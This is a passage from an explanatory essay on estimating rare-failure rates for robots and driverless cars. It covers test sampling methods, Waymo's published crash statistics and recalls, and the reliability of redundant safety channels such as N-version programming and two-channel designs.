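Splitting methods similarly reduce the number of runs needed by dividing a rare event into steps. For example, a tester could define six levels of danger by how close the robot gets to a picker, with a one in ten chance of reaching each level from the one before. The simulator copies the runs that reach a level and continues them from there. The tester then multiplies the fractions of runs that reach each level to estimate the probability of failure. If the stages were independent, about 5,400 runs in each, or 32,400 in total, would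 be enough to estimate a failure probability of one in a million with a relative error of 10 per cent.

A good test distribution is harder to choose when the tester doesn't know what causes the failures. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) use a statistical model to learn where the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions lies, then concentrate the tests there. They tried this on a simulated car following another and on a simulated drone that has to stay within a band of heights. According to DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article on the same work, the method gave less variable estimates and tighter upper limits than plain sampling in both cases.

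Traffic is more complicated because every surrounding driver makes a new decision every moment, and hardly any of those decisions affect whether there is a crash. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng and colleagues trained simulated drivers to create dangerous situations for the car under test. They left the uneventful moments out of the training data so that the simulated drivers learnt from the few critical ones.

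*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) extends this approach by adapting the surrounding traffic to the vehicle under test, since traffic designed to expose one vehicle's weaknesses may be a poor test of another's. It tests three automated vehicles in the adaptive traffic and in an earlier version, and compares the estimated crash rates and the number of tests needed. The crash rates are for modelled traffic, so their accuracy depends on how closely the modelled drivers behave like real ones.

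### The failures that the sampler never visits

Suppose the warehouse robot has a second weakness. In one encounter in 10,000, a picker is kneeling below the scanner's beam, and the robot hits the picker in one in twenty of those cases. This adds five failures per million encounters, so the true probability is six in a million. The tester's 900 runs contain no kneeling pickers, so the estimate is still one in a million, with an estimated error of 10 per cent, although it is too low by a factor of six.

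The test results don't reveal the mistake, because the error bar measures only how much the sampled runs vary. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove this for a simple case in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*. For example, a robot might fail if its sideways position error, which follows a bell curve, is more than 4.75 standard deviations to the left or right. The probability of failure on each side is about one in a million. If the tester centres the samples on the right-hand limit, about half the runs fail and the estimate for that side quickly becomes precise. A sample would land beyond the left-hand limit only about once in 10²¹ runs, so the estimate of the total failure probability settles at half the true value.

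The sampler could in principle reach both sides, so its estimate would be correct on average over an impractically large number of tests. In any practical test, the estimate would almost certainly be too low. Arief and colleagues warn that splitting methods may have the same problem. In the warehouse, a splitting method based on distance might discard runs with kneeling pickers early if the pickers start far from the robot.

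As a precaution, testers can draw some of the runs from the ordinary operational profile. DNV calls this a defensive mixture. If a tenth of the runs are ordinary, no run can have a weight above ten. This cap prevents a few highly unusual results from dominating the estimate and allows Dietrich and colleagues to calculate a valid upper limit.

But the mixture is a poor way to discover an unsuspected weakness. Of 1,000 runs, 100 would be ordinary, and the chance that any of them included a collision with a kneeling picker is about 1 in 2,000. By the zero-failure bound, ruling out an unsuspected weakness with a probability of one in a million per run, with 95 per cent confidence, would take three million ordinary runs, and therefore 30 million runs in total. Importance sampling therefore avoids the limit only for failures in conditions that the tester has already identified or a search program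 has already found.

Arief and colleagues propose a different safeguard. They train a neural network to outline the region of failures, and adjust it so that the outline contains every dangerous situation, even if it also contains some safe ones. Sampling that region gives an upper limit on the failure probability. The guarantee requires, roughly, that making every condition harsher never turns a failure into a success. That is plausible for braking distance and floor friction, but less so for a camera that recognises people, which may miss someone in one pose and detect them in a more awkward one.

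### Proving most cases and sampling the rest

A mathematical proof can rule out failures in places that no sampler has visited. Ray and Thakkar combine the two methods: their software proves what it can about a program and samples only the remaining inputs. If the remaining inputs make up a fraction w of those that occur in use, and the target failure probability is τ, the number of failure-free runs needed at 95 per cent confidence is

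n = 3w / τ

For a target of one failure in a billion runs, testing alone takes three billion runs. A proof that covers all but a thousandth of the inputs cuts that to three million, and one that covers all but a millionth cuts it to 3,000.

In one of their examples, a program always answers correctly when its input is below 50, which happens 99.43 per cent of the time. A single proof covers all those cases, so the software samples only inputs of 50 or more. Each test is then about 176 times as informative as one drawn from ordinary use.

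Ray and Thakkar tried the method on 126 small programs from a software verification competition and obtained an exact failure rate for 59 of them. They started with 601 programs, but 158 used features that their software does not support, such as pointers and decimal numbers, and others dropped out for other reasons. The lack of support for decimal numbers is a problem for robot software, which uses them heavily. The method also assumes that the tester knows exactly how often each input occurs and, in its present form, that the inputs are independent.

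A partial proof reduces the testing time a robot needs only if testers can create the unproved situations at will. If a proof covered 99.9 per cent of the warehouse robot's hours, 30,000 hours without a failure in the remaining situations would be enough. Collecting those hours during the robot's normal work would take 30 million hours.

He, Jia and colleagues (2025), with Feng as corresponding author, propose a similar combination for robots and driverless cars in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*. They think it impractical to prove that such a machine is safe in every situation. They would instead prove it safe in a limited set of situations and use statistics to show that the risk from all others is below a threshold. This is a research plan, and they do not apply it to a complete robot.

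Its most useful part lists what must total less than the threshold: the failure rate measured in simulation, plus possible errors from a limited number of runs (the statistical error), from a wrong operational profile, and from differences between the robot's behaviour in the simulator and in reality. Suppose the threshold is one failure in a million encounters, the measured rate is 0.2 in a million and the statistical error is 0.1 in a million. The other two errors together must then be less than 0.7 in a million.

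### Whether simulated failure rates match real ones

In the example with the wet floor, the profile's weight of 1/100,000 came from multiplying two frequencies, which is correct only if they are independent. If pickers hurry when it rains, and close encounters on a wet floor are five times as common as the profile assumes, the failure probability is also five times the estimate. Counting these encounters directly would avoid the assumption, but the owner would have to record about ten million encounters to see a hundred close ones on a wet floor. Kim acknowledges a similar weakness in ROBOGATE, which varies an object's mass and size independently although larger objects tend to be heavier.

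People also change their behaviour in response to the robot. Pickers who have seen it stop many times may start stepping out in front of it, so a profile recorded before the robot arrived can underestimate the danger.

There is some evidence that simulation finds failures that also occur in reality. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes track tests of a driverless car with a dummy pedestrian. Researchers repeated two scenarios in which the car had failed in simulation, and five of the eight track runs were also unsafe. In one, the car braked, inched forward repeatedly while the dummy hesitated, and then hit it.

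However, the distances in simulation matched those on the track poorly. In one scenario, the car stayed at least 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 metres on the track. In another, the smallest distance ranged from 3 to 14 metres across track runs. Eight runs are also too few to establish a rate, because five unsafe runs out of eight are compatible with a true rate between about 25 and 90 per cent.

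Results can differ greatly even between two simulators. Kim further trained GR00T N1.6, an NVIDIA model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions, on tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. The model then succeeded in 97.65 per cent of LIBERO's tests but in none of ROBOGATE's 68 scenarios, which run in a different simulator. A conventional control program completed all 68.

Kim attributes the difference to the change of simulator and says in one place that the surroundings and the camera stayed the same, but elsewhere lists different objects, layouts and camera positions. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of the simulator. It does show that a high score in one virtual setting can be almost useless for predicting the score in another. Kim plans 500 trials on a real Franka arm to check the simulated boundary.

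None of these experiments compares a simulated rate of rare failures with a real one. Zhao and colleagues (2025) say that testers lack rigorous methods for measuring a simulator's realism and converting it into a risk. As a first step, they suggest a way to define how faithfully synthetic tests reproduce the real risk.

The simulator's errors must also be rare. If it wrongly passes the robot in one encounter in 100,000, it can miss ten times as many failures as a threshold of one in a million allows. To show directly that such errors occur less than once in a million encounters, the owner would have to replay three million real encounters in the simulator and find none in which the robot failed in reality but passed in simulation. A robot not yet in service has no such record, and the real failure rate needed for a comparison can come only from machines that have already worked among people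 for a very long time.

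## What the record of driverless cars shows

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles, according to Waymo's published safety data. This is the largest available trial of whether people can learn how safe a robot is by watching it work. Other operators publish little or nothing about their mileage (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*), so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

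At an average of 25 miles an hour, 271.3 million miles is about 11 million hours of driving. The owner of the warehouse robot would need almost three times as many hours, all without a serious injury, to support the target of one per ten million hours.

### How many miles it takes to measure a death rate

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo's, had 55 cars at the time and had covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

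American traffic killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles, and the zero-failure bound for that rate is 275 million miles. Showing that driverless cars are better than human drivers takes much longer. If human drivers kill λ₀ people per mile and driverless cars kill λ₁, the necessary number of miles is

n = λ₁ × [2.487 / (λ₀ − λ₁)]²

The 2.487 is the sum of 1.645, for 95 per cent confidence, and 0.842, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, so detecting a small improvement takes very many miles.

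| What the cars have to show | Miles | Years for 100 cars driving day and night |
|---|---|---|
| A death rate no worse than the human one, with no deaths at all | 275 million | 12.5 |
| What their death rate is, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 400 |
| A death rate 20 per cent below the human one | 11 billion | 518 |
| A death rate 5 per cent below the human one | 215 billion | nearly 10,000 |

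Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before they release the cars.

Waymo reached 271 million miles by putting its driverless cars into service. They drove more than 220 million of those miles in the 18 months after the end of 2024, a distance that would have taken a test fleet of a hundred cars ten years.

At the 2013 death rate for human drivers, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles. The chance of no deaths at that rate is 5.2 per cent, so even a record with none would have fallen just short of showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that the driverless cars had a lower death rate.

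### Which fatal crashes to count

By the end of September 2025, at least two people had died in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo, so the record is not perfect by at least some ways of counting.

On a Sunday evening in January 2025, a fast-moving vehicle ran into a line of cars at a traffic light in San Francisco, killing a passenger in one of them. An empty Waymo was also in the line, and Waymo reported its speed as zero to the American road safety regulator, NHTSA (2025). Shaban, a reporter for NBC Bay Area, described the crash as the first fatal collision in the United States to involve a car with no one in the driver's seat, and wrote that nobody was blaming the Waymo.

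The second death was in Tempe, Arizona, on 14 September 2025. An 18-year-old motorcyclist collided with a Waymo that was turning. Seconds later a Chevrolet Camaro struck him and its driver left the scene, according to Tempe Police's *Timeline Shows 19-Year-Old at Tempe Tavern Before Fatal Hit-and-Run* (2025). Waymo says, in an account also filed with NHTSA (2025), that the car was slowing for a pedestrian before a right turn when the motorcycle hit its rear left corner.

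There may have been a third fatal crash. Waymo's figures to June 2026 imply three crashes with a serious injury or a death, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix, and all three could have been fatal. Waymo leaves a crash out of these figures until it has obtained the police report.

Two deaths where the national rate predicts three are little evidence that a fleet is safer than human drivers, since an equally dangerous fleet would have two or fewer about 43 per cent of the time. The comparison also mixes two kinds of rate. Waymo illustrates the difference with two cars that each drive 100 miles and then collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A company that counts every crash its own cars are in should use the second kind of rate for human drivers too.

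Teoh and colleagues' data allow a comparison with human drivers for fatal crashes. On ordinary streets in and around four of Waymo's cities, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's vehicles would be expected to be in six fatal crashes over the miles they have driven. The chance of two or fewer would be about 6 per cent, which is suggestive but above the customary 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. With a third fatal crash, the relevant figure would be the chance of three or fewer, which is 15 per cent.

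Human crash data do not sort drivers by fault, so they cannot be fairly compared with a count of only the crashes that the driverless car caused, which many people would prefer to use. That count is zero according to the accounts above, but a fair comparison would also have to exclude every human driver who was hit while waiting at a light.

Fault is also hard to assign. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviews 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which an airbag went off or someone was hurt. In 48 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo, and in another 24 someone hit it from a different direction. This seems to be strong evidence that the cars were rarely at fault, though the Waymo may have stopped for no good reason before a few of the rear-end crashes, and most of the crash descriptions come from Waymo.

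### Injuries happen often enough to measure

Kalra and Paddock's second formula explains why injuries are so much easier to measure than deaths. To estimate a rate to within a fraction δ, with 95 per cent confidence, a tester has to see

x = (1.96 / δ)²

events. An estimate within 20 per cent takes 96 events, whatever they are. American drivers injure about 70 times as many people as they kill, so the 96 injuries arrive in a seventieth of the miles.

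Waymo's data to June 2026 bear this out. The company publishes rates and differences, from which these approximate counts follow:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82 per cent fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82 per cent fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95 per cent fewer |

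With 183 injury crashes, chance alone makes Waymo's own rate uncertain by about 15 per cent. A count of three is much less precise and is compatible with a long-run average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. Even 8.8 is far below 58, so the reduction in serious injuries is real unless the 58 is badly wrong. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small.

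Most of the doubt concerns the figures for human drivers. Waymo takes them from police reports in the counties where it operates, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It raises the human injury rate because Americans are thought not to report 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. Without this adjustment, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74 per cent lower than the human one. The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police data omit vehicles that were not hit.

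Teoh and colleagues, with support from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, used a different method. They started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. After removing repeat reports of the same event, they had 977 incidents. Some were trivial, such as a parking barrier coming down on a car, so the three researchers read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police, counting "maybe" as yes.

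That left 64 crashes involving driverless Waymos in 50 million miles:

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76 per cent lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35 per cent lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71 per cent lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3 per cent higher |
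| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68 per cent lower |

The overall reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 75 per cent. The Austin figure is very uncertain because it comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles, which is compatible with anything from an eighth of the human crash rate to nearly four times that rate.

For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Teoh and colleagues include Oakland and other places around the bay, whereas Waymo's figure reflects the busy streets its cars mostly use and is adjusted for unreported crashes. The two figures also cover different years and count injuries differently. Waymo's cars have 90 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the company's comparison and 76 per cent fewer in Teoh and colleagues'. But because reasonable choices of method can change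 the human rate fivefold, a claim that driverless cars are slightly safer than people would depend entirely on those choices.

The institute's study is not fully independent of Waymo. It uses Waymo's own mileage data, and two of the researchers had previously written a checklist for such studies with Waymo staff. The crash reports also come from the operators. Teoh and colleagues cite a consent order between NHTSA and Cruise, a former rival of Waymo, which had failed to report a crash fully.

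Injuries fell partly because many of the cars were empty. Of the 64 Waymos in the institute's crashes, 31 had nobody inside. The empty cars cannot explain the similar fall in airbag deployments, though, because airbags also go off in an empty car.

Zipper (2026) answers the title question of *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* with "We Don't Know". He is right that we don't know whether they are safer when it comes to deaths. For injuries, there is now good evidence that Waymo's cars do better than the average driver on the streets they have used. Teoh and colleagues warn that beating this average does not make a car "safe", because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. They also decline to extend their result to other companies or to cities where Waymo has yet to start.

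Driverless cars probably avoid many of the crashes that kill people now, because they have no drunk drivers and never speed. But inferring their death rate from their injury rate assumes that the remaining deaths will have the same causes as the injuries already counted. A new kind of fault could kill someone without first causing many injuries.

### A fault with school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its lights flashing while children get on or off. Waymo's cars had long had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025 the company issued a software release that changed how the cars predict what others on the road will do. As a result, a Waymo waiting behind a school bus could wrongly conclude that it was in the way, and drive on past. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's chronology:

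| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | The new release is in wide use |
| 22 September | First known case: a car slows to 5 miles an hour, then passes a bus |
| October | Engineers notice more such cases and find the cause |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a correction in all 3,067 cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides on a formal recall |

Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations from the fault and no collisions, so the fault added nothing to the injury totals. Understanding AI estimates that Waymo drove more than 100 million miles in seven months, which implies roughly 25 million miles while the faulty software was in general use, or about one citation per two million miles. The useful figure is the failure rate per meeting with a stopped school bus, because each meeting is a demand, but the recall report does not give the number of meetings.

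The correction did not end the problem. Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes by the time of the recall. According to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, the Austin school district complained that five of them came after Waymo's 5 November letter saying the updates were in place. Some of those cars may not yet have received the update, which took until 17 November to roll out.

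On 12 January 2026, a remote worker in Michigan answered "No" to a prompt, and a Waymo in Austin then passed a school bus whose stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The agency lists another case from 14 January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) describes one from 25 March. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, says the recall failed to fully address the issue. In the 12 January case, at least, the immediate cause was the remote worker's answer, so correcting the original fault would not have been enough to prevent it.

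A change elsewhere in the software brought out the school-bus fault in an old feature. Every earlier mile in which a car encountered a school bus was therefore evidence about software the cars no longer ran. The fault shows why Daniels and Tudor propose that a change should restart the count of hours unless someone can justify keeping the old ones, although the rule looks rather strict for a company that updates its software so often.

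Waymo combines all its releases in one total because smaller groups would give less certain results, and because research on earlier safety features, such as automatic braking, has done the same. The total can show how the service has affected road safety so far, but not whether the current release is safe. If a release lasts 25 million miles without a death, the zero-failure bound on its death rate is 12 per 100 million miles, 11 times the human rate.

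The total also combines five cities, with 92 million miles in Phoenix but fewer than nine million in Atlanta. Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over that distance. Even at the human crash rate, the chance of having none would be around 15 per cent. None of the five cities gets much snow, so there is little evidence in the record about driving in it.

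The evidence also leaves out freeways. Waymo's comparison covers only ordinary streets because its freeway mileage is still small, and the institute's study excludes freeways, where 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. No number of safe miles on city streets can show whether the cars are ready for faster roads. Waymo paused its freeway driving in May 2026.

### When stopping does harm

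Two accidents show how much depends on where a driverless car stops and what it does next. Understanding AI describes both.

On a rainy Saturday in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto US 101 just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. The car was not qualified for freeways, so it stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres beyond the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles drove round it, but two minutes and 18 seconds after it stopped, a fifth, a Honda, collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

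Because no one collided with the Waymo, the crash does not count under the company's rules for comparing its cars with human drivers, although it would not have happened if the car had kept off the freeway or stopped somewhere else. The rule is reasonable for matching police data, but it excludes a kind of harm that a badly placed stop can cause. Crashes in which someone runs into a stopped Waymo do count. According to Teoh and colleagues, other drivers ran into the back of Waymos 40 per cent less often than into the back of human-driven cars, but 13 such crashes were not quite enough to rule out there being no difference.

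In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard, but she ended up underneath. After stopping, it pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions because it clears the lane, but the car did so without registering that there was a person under it.

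A manufacturer might respond by making its cars stay put after a collision, and Understanding AI suspects that Waymo did something like this. In November 2025 a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a moving Waymo, which braked from 35 miles an hour and was going four when it ran over his foot. It then stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes, until rescuers lifted it off. This car should have moved, whereas the one in San Francisco should have stayed where it was, so a rule always to stop or always to move would be wrong in one of these cases. The car has to detect what is under its wheels, or somebody has to tell it.

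Such events are so rare that they hardly affect a crash rate, but they can determine whether a company survives. Teoh and colleagues write that Cruise's crash and the 2018 crash in Tempe, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, were enough to damage public confidence and shut down driverless programmes.

### Judging a car before release and after years of use

Kalra and Paddock's argument was about the evidence a company could gather before letting the public use its cars, so Waymo's 271 million miles do not refute it. Waymo drove 74,000 miles without a driver in Phoenix in 2020, the year it opened its service there to the public. With no deaths, that mileage supports an upper limit of one death in about 25,000 miles, which is about 3,700 times the human rate. A measured death rate therefore could not have justified the release. Passengers, pedestrians and other drivers were exposed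 to the risk while Waymo gathered the evidence.

One argument for accepting this is that waiting causes harm. Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled the release of cars only marginally safer than human drivers, and found that it would prevent more harm than waiting for nearly perfect ones. The argument depends on the cars being safer, which nobody has measured before release. A fleet that turned out to be more dangerous would do more damage the faster it grew. Kalra and Paddock propose pilot projects and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in, and staged deployment follows the same reasoning.

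Waymo also has evidence that does not depend on mileage. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put a simulated Waymo in the place of each human driver. When it replaced the driver who had started the crash, it avoided every crash, and when it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82 per cent. This helps to judge how the car copes with people's mistakes, but it cannot reveal mistakes that only a driverless car would make, because human drivers caused all the reconstructed crashes.

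Waymo uses a safety case, not its crash record, to decide whether each release is safe enough before deploying it. It later uses the crash record to check whether those decisions were sound, and the injury record has supported them. The release of 20 August 2025 had been through the same process, but Waymo discovered the fault in how its cars responded to school buses only after the cars had begun to pass them.

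## Evidence that a safety barrier works when called on

Waymo could measure its injury rate only by sending driverless cars out among the public. A safety barrier lets a robot's builder collect much of the evidence before deployment, because someone gets hurt only if a dangerous situation arises and the barrier fails in it.

### Splitting one rare event into two commoner ones

Suppose the warehouse has become busier, so that the robot now endangers a picker once in 1,000 hours, and the scanner fails to stop it on one such occasion in 10,000. Multiplying the demand rate by the probability of failure on demand gives the harm rate:

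10⁻³ per hour × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

If every failed stop seriously injures someone, this is exactly the target of one serious injury in ten million hours.

The owner can measure both the demand rate and the scanner's probability of failing on demand. Estimating the demand rate to within 20 per cent takes about 96 demands, which a hundred robots would meet in 40 days. Testing the scanner takes 30,000 demands without a failure. A rig that slides a dummy into the robot's path once a minute would produce that many in 500 hours, whereas testing the whole robot would take 30 million hours.

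All of this saving comes from staging the demands. If they arose only in normal work, at one per 1,000 hours, the owner would again have to wait 30 million hours for 30,000 of them.

This is the exception that Butler and Finelli allow for systems that act seldom and are quick to test. They calculate how long a tester would wait, on average, for the first failure of a system that just meets their target of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, if each test takes a tenth of a second:

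| How often the system receives an input | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 31.7 years |
| Once a day | 1.32 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

They warn that the table is optimistic. A tester cannot choose how often a system receives inputs, and systems that receive few inputs usually take longer to process each one. Checking the answer also takes time. Some of these problems do not apply to the scanner, because a minute per test is already realistic and anyone can see whether the robot stopped.

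But the scanner only partly fits the exception. Demands on it are rare, yet it takes readings many times a second, and its condition when a demand arrives may depend on everything that has happened since the last restart or cleaning. A rig that presents a dummy every minute never tests a scanner that has gathered dust for 1,000 hours without a demand. The tester would have to age some of the scanners first and use dummies that vary as much as the pickers do.

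### When the demand and the failure share a cause

Multiplying the two figures is correct only if the scanner is no more likely to fail during a real demand than during a test. Suppose one demand in a hundred arises because cold air from the loading door fogs the navigation camera, and the same fog blinds the scanner. The scanner then fails on all of those demands and on one in 10,000 of the rest:

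0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0101

The robot injures someone about once in 99,000 hours, a hundred times the target rate. The scanner could still pass all 30,000 tests, because the rig stands in a dry hall.

| Share of demands whose cause also blinds the scanner | Serious injuries per hour | Hours per injury |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 910,000 |
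| 1 in 100 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 99,000 |

If even one demand in 10,000 has a shared cause, the harm rate doubles. Staged demands can't show that shared causes are this rare, because the tester chooses what causes each demand. Only demands that arise naturally in the warehouse can show this, and it takes 30 million hours to collect 30,000 of them.

Engineers look for causes that could make the robot's normal control and its safety barrier fail together. They list what the two share, such as a power supply, a mounting bracket or the air their sensors look through. For each item, they either separate the two systems or test the barrier under the condition that could disable both, for example by filling the test hall with fog. This method covers only the causes that someone has thought of.

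### Programs written separately can fail together

If one barrier isn't reliable enough, a second can be added. Two barriers that each fail on one demand in 1,000 would both fail on one in a million if their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli consider independence a reasonable assumption for physical faults if the parts have separate housings and power supplies and enough shielding. The same argument doesn't cover design mistakes, because they come from human reasoning.

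In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification. The programs all run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently.

Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar reflections whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been tested on several million cases.

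Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But on some inputs, eight programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, at the average rate of 0.0007 per input, the chance of this happening even once in a million tests would have been less than one in a trillion. The statistical test rejected independence at the 99 per cent level, and Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments agreed.

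Knight and Leveson had expected this, because people tend to make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem even when working alone. When the two researchers asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

Most of the students had only a few months' work experience, so professionals might have done better. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. However, experience in industry supports the experiment's result. The original paper cites Taylor's finding that about half of the redundant software systems in practical use in Europe had common faults.

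According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the method is attracting interest again because language models have made programs cheap to write. But the versions may not be independent, since several programs written by one model could well contain the same faults.

Butler and Finelli show that a reliability claim can depend heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. Suppose three programs vote once a second, each gives a wrong answer to one input in a million, and the system fails when at least two are wrong on the same input. If the programs fail independently, the system's failure probability is about 3p² per input, where p is the failure probability of one program, or 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the hourly probability could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred.

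Experiments can show that fairly unreliable programs do not fail independently, but they cannot establish that very reliable programs do. Suppose each of two programs fails about once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If joint failures actually happen once in ten million hours, a tester could run the system for a hundred years and still have less than a one in ten chance of seeing one. Anyone who took that clean record as proof of independence would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of 1,000.

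Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain the joint failures by differences in difficulty. A channel is one complete path from sensing a problem to stopping the machine. If one channel fails on a demand, the demand was probably a hard one, so the other channel is also more likely to fail. The probability that both fail is

p₁ × p₂ + covariance

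where the covariance measures how far the two channels find the same demands difficult. Suppose one demand in a hundred is hard, and each channel fails on a tenth of the hard demands and on no others. Each channel then fails on one demand in 1,000. Together they fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the figure for independent channels.

The pair is still ten times better than either channel alone, so the second channel helps. Littlewood and Rushby point to Airbus flight controls that use diverse software, which have been in service for a very long time with apparently no critical failure. But nobody knows the covariance for a particular pair, so the assessor can't put a number on the improvement.

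### A second channel simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby, like Bertolino and Strigini, consider the probability that the second channel contains any design fault, and so avoid the covariance.

The idea came from the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought anyone could plausibly claim that so much code was free of faults, so the requirement was that it fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The other is hard-wired and much simpler, and an assessor might reasonably believe its design has no faults.

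Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. If the simple channel is perfect, the system cannot fail. If it is imperfect, they assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever the complex channel does. The probability that the system fails is then at most

p_A × p_B

The two probabilities can be multiplied here because whether the simple channel is perfect depends on its whole design and doesn't change from one demand to the next. A hard demand may cause the complex channel to fail, but it has no effect on whether the simple channel is perfect.

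In practice the assessor has to estimate both probabilities, and a shared mistake could affect both estimates. If the complex channel fails in testing because somebody misunderstood what the system was for, the simple channel may embody the same misunderstanding. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for everything the channels have in common, and treat any such fault as certain to defeat both:

probability of failure on demand ≤ C + P_A × P_B

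They think an assessor could plausibly put C as low as 10⁻⁷, but they recommend 10⁻⁵, in line with the limits British assessors place on such claims.

Suppose the warehouse robot also has a pressure-sensitive bumper wired directly to the brakes, and moves slowly enough for the bumper to prevent a serious injury. The scanner fails on one demand in 10,000, and the assessor estimates a one in ten chance that the bumper's design has a fault. The bound is 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁴ × 0.1, or two failures in 100,000 demands. At one demand per 1,000 hours, the robot would injure someone at most once in 50 million hours, which is five times better than the target.

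C makes up half of that bound, so even certainty about the bumper would only halve it. Fog does not affect a bumper, which is a good reason to choose a second channel that works on a different physical principle. But both channels act through the same brakes, so a C of 10⁻⁵ is defensible only if the brakes fail no more often than that.

A single fault also disproves a claim of perfection. If testing or analysis finds one in the simple channel, Littlewood and Rushby require the owner to replace the whole channel. A proof of correctness does not guarantee perfection either, because the specification it relies on may be wrong. In *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-Based Systems*, Zhao (2016) derives worst-case claims from tests, proofs and the developers' record, but concedes that some of the results are very conservative.

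A second channel that can stop the robot also adds unnecessary stops. In a warehouse, each one delays the robot by a few seconds, but on a fast road they could cause crashes.

### How machinery standards calculate a failure rate

Littlewood and Rushby leave hardware failures out of their calculation for simplicity. Engineers understand them better, and machinery standards include a procedure for calculating how often they occur.

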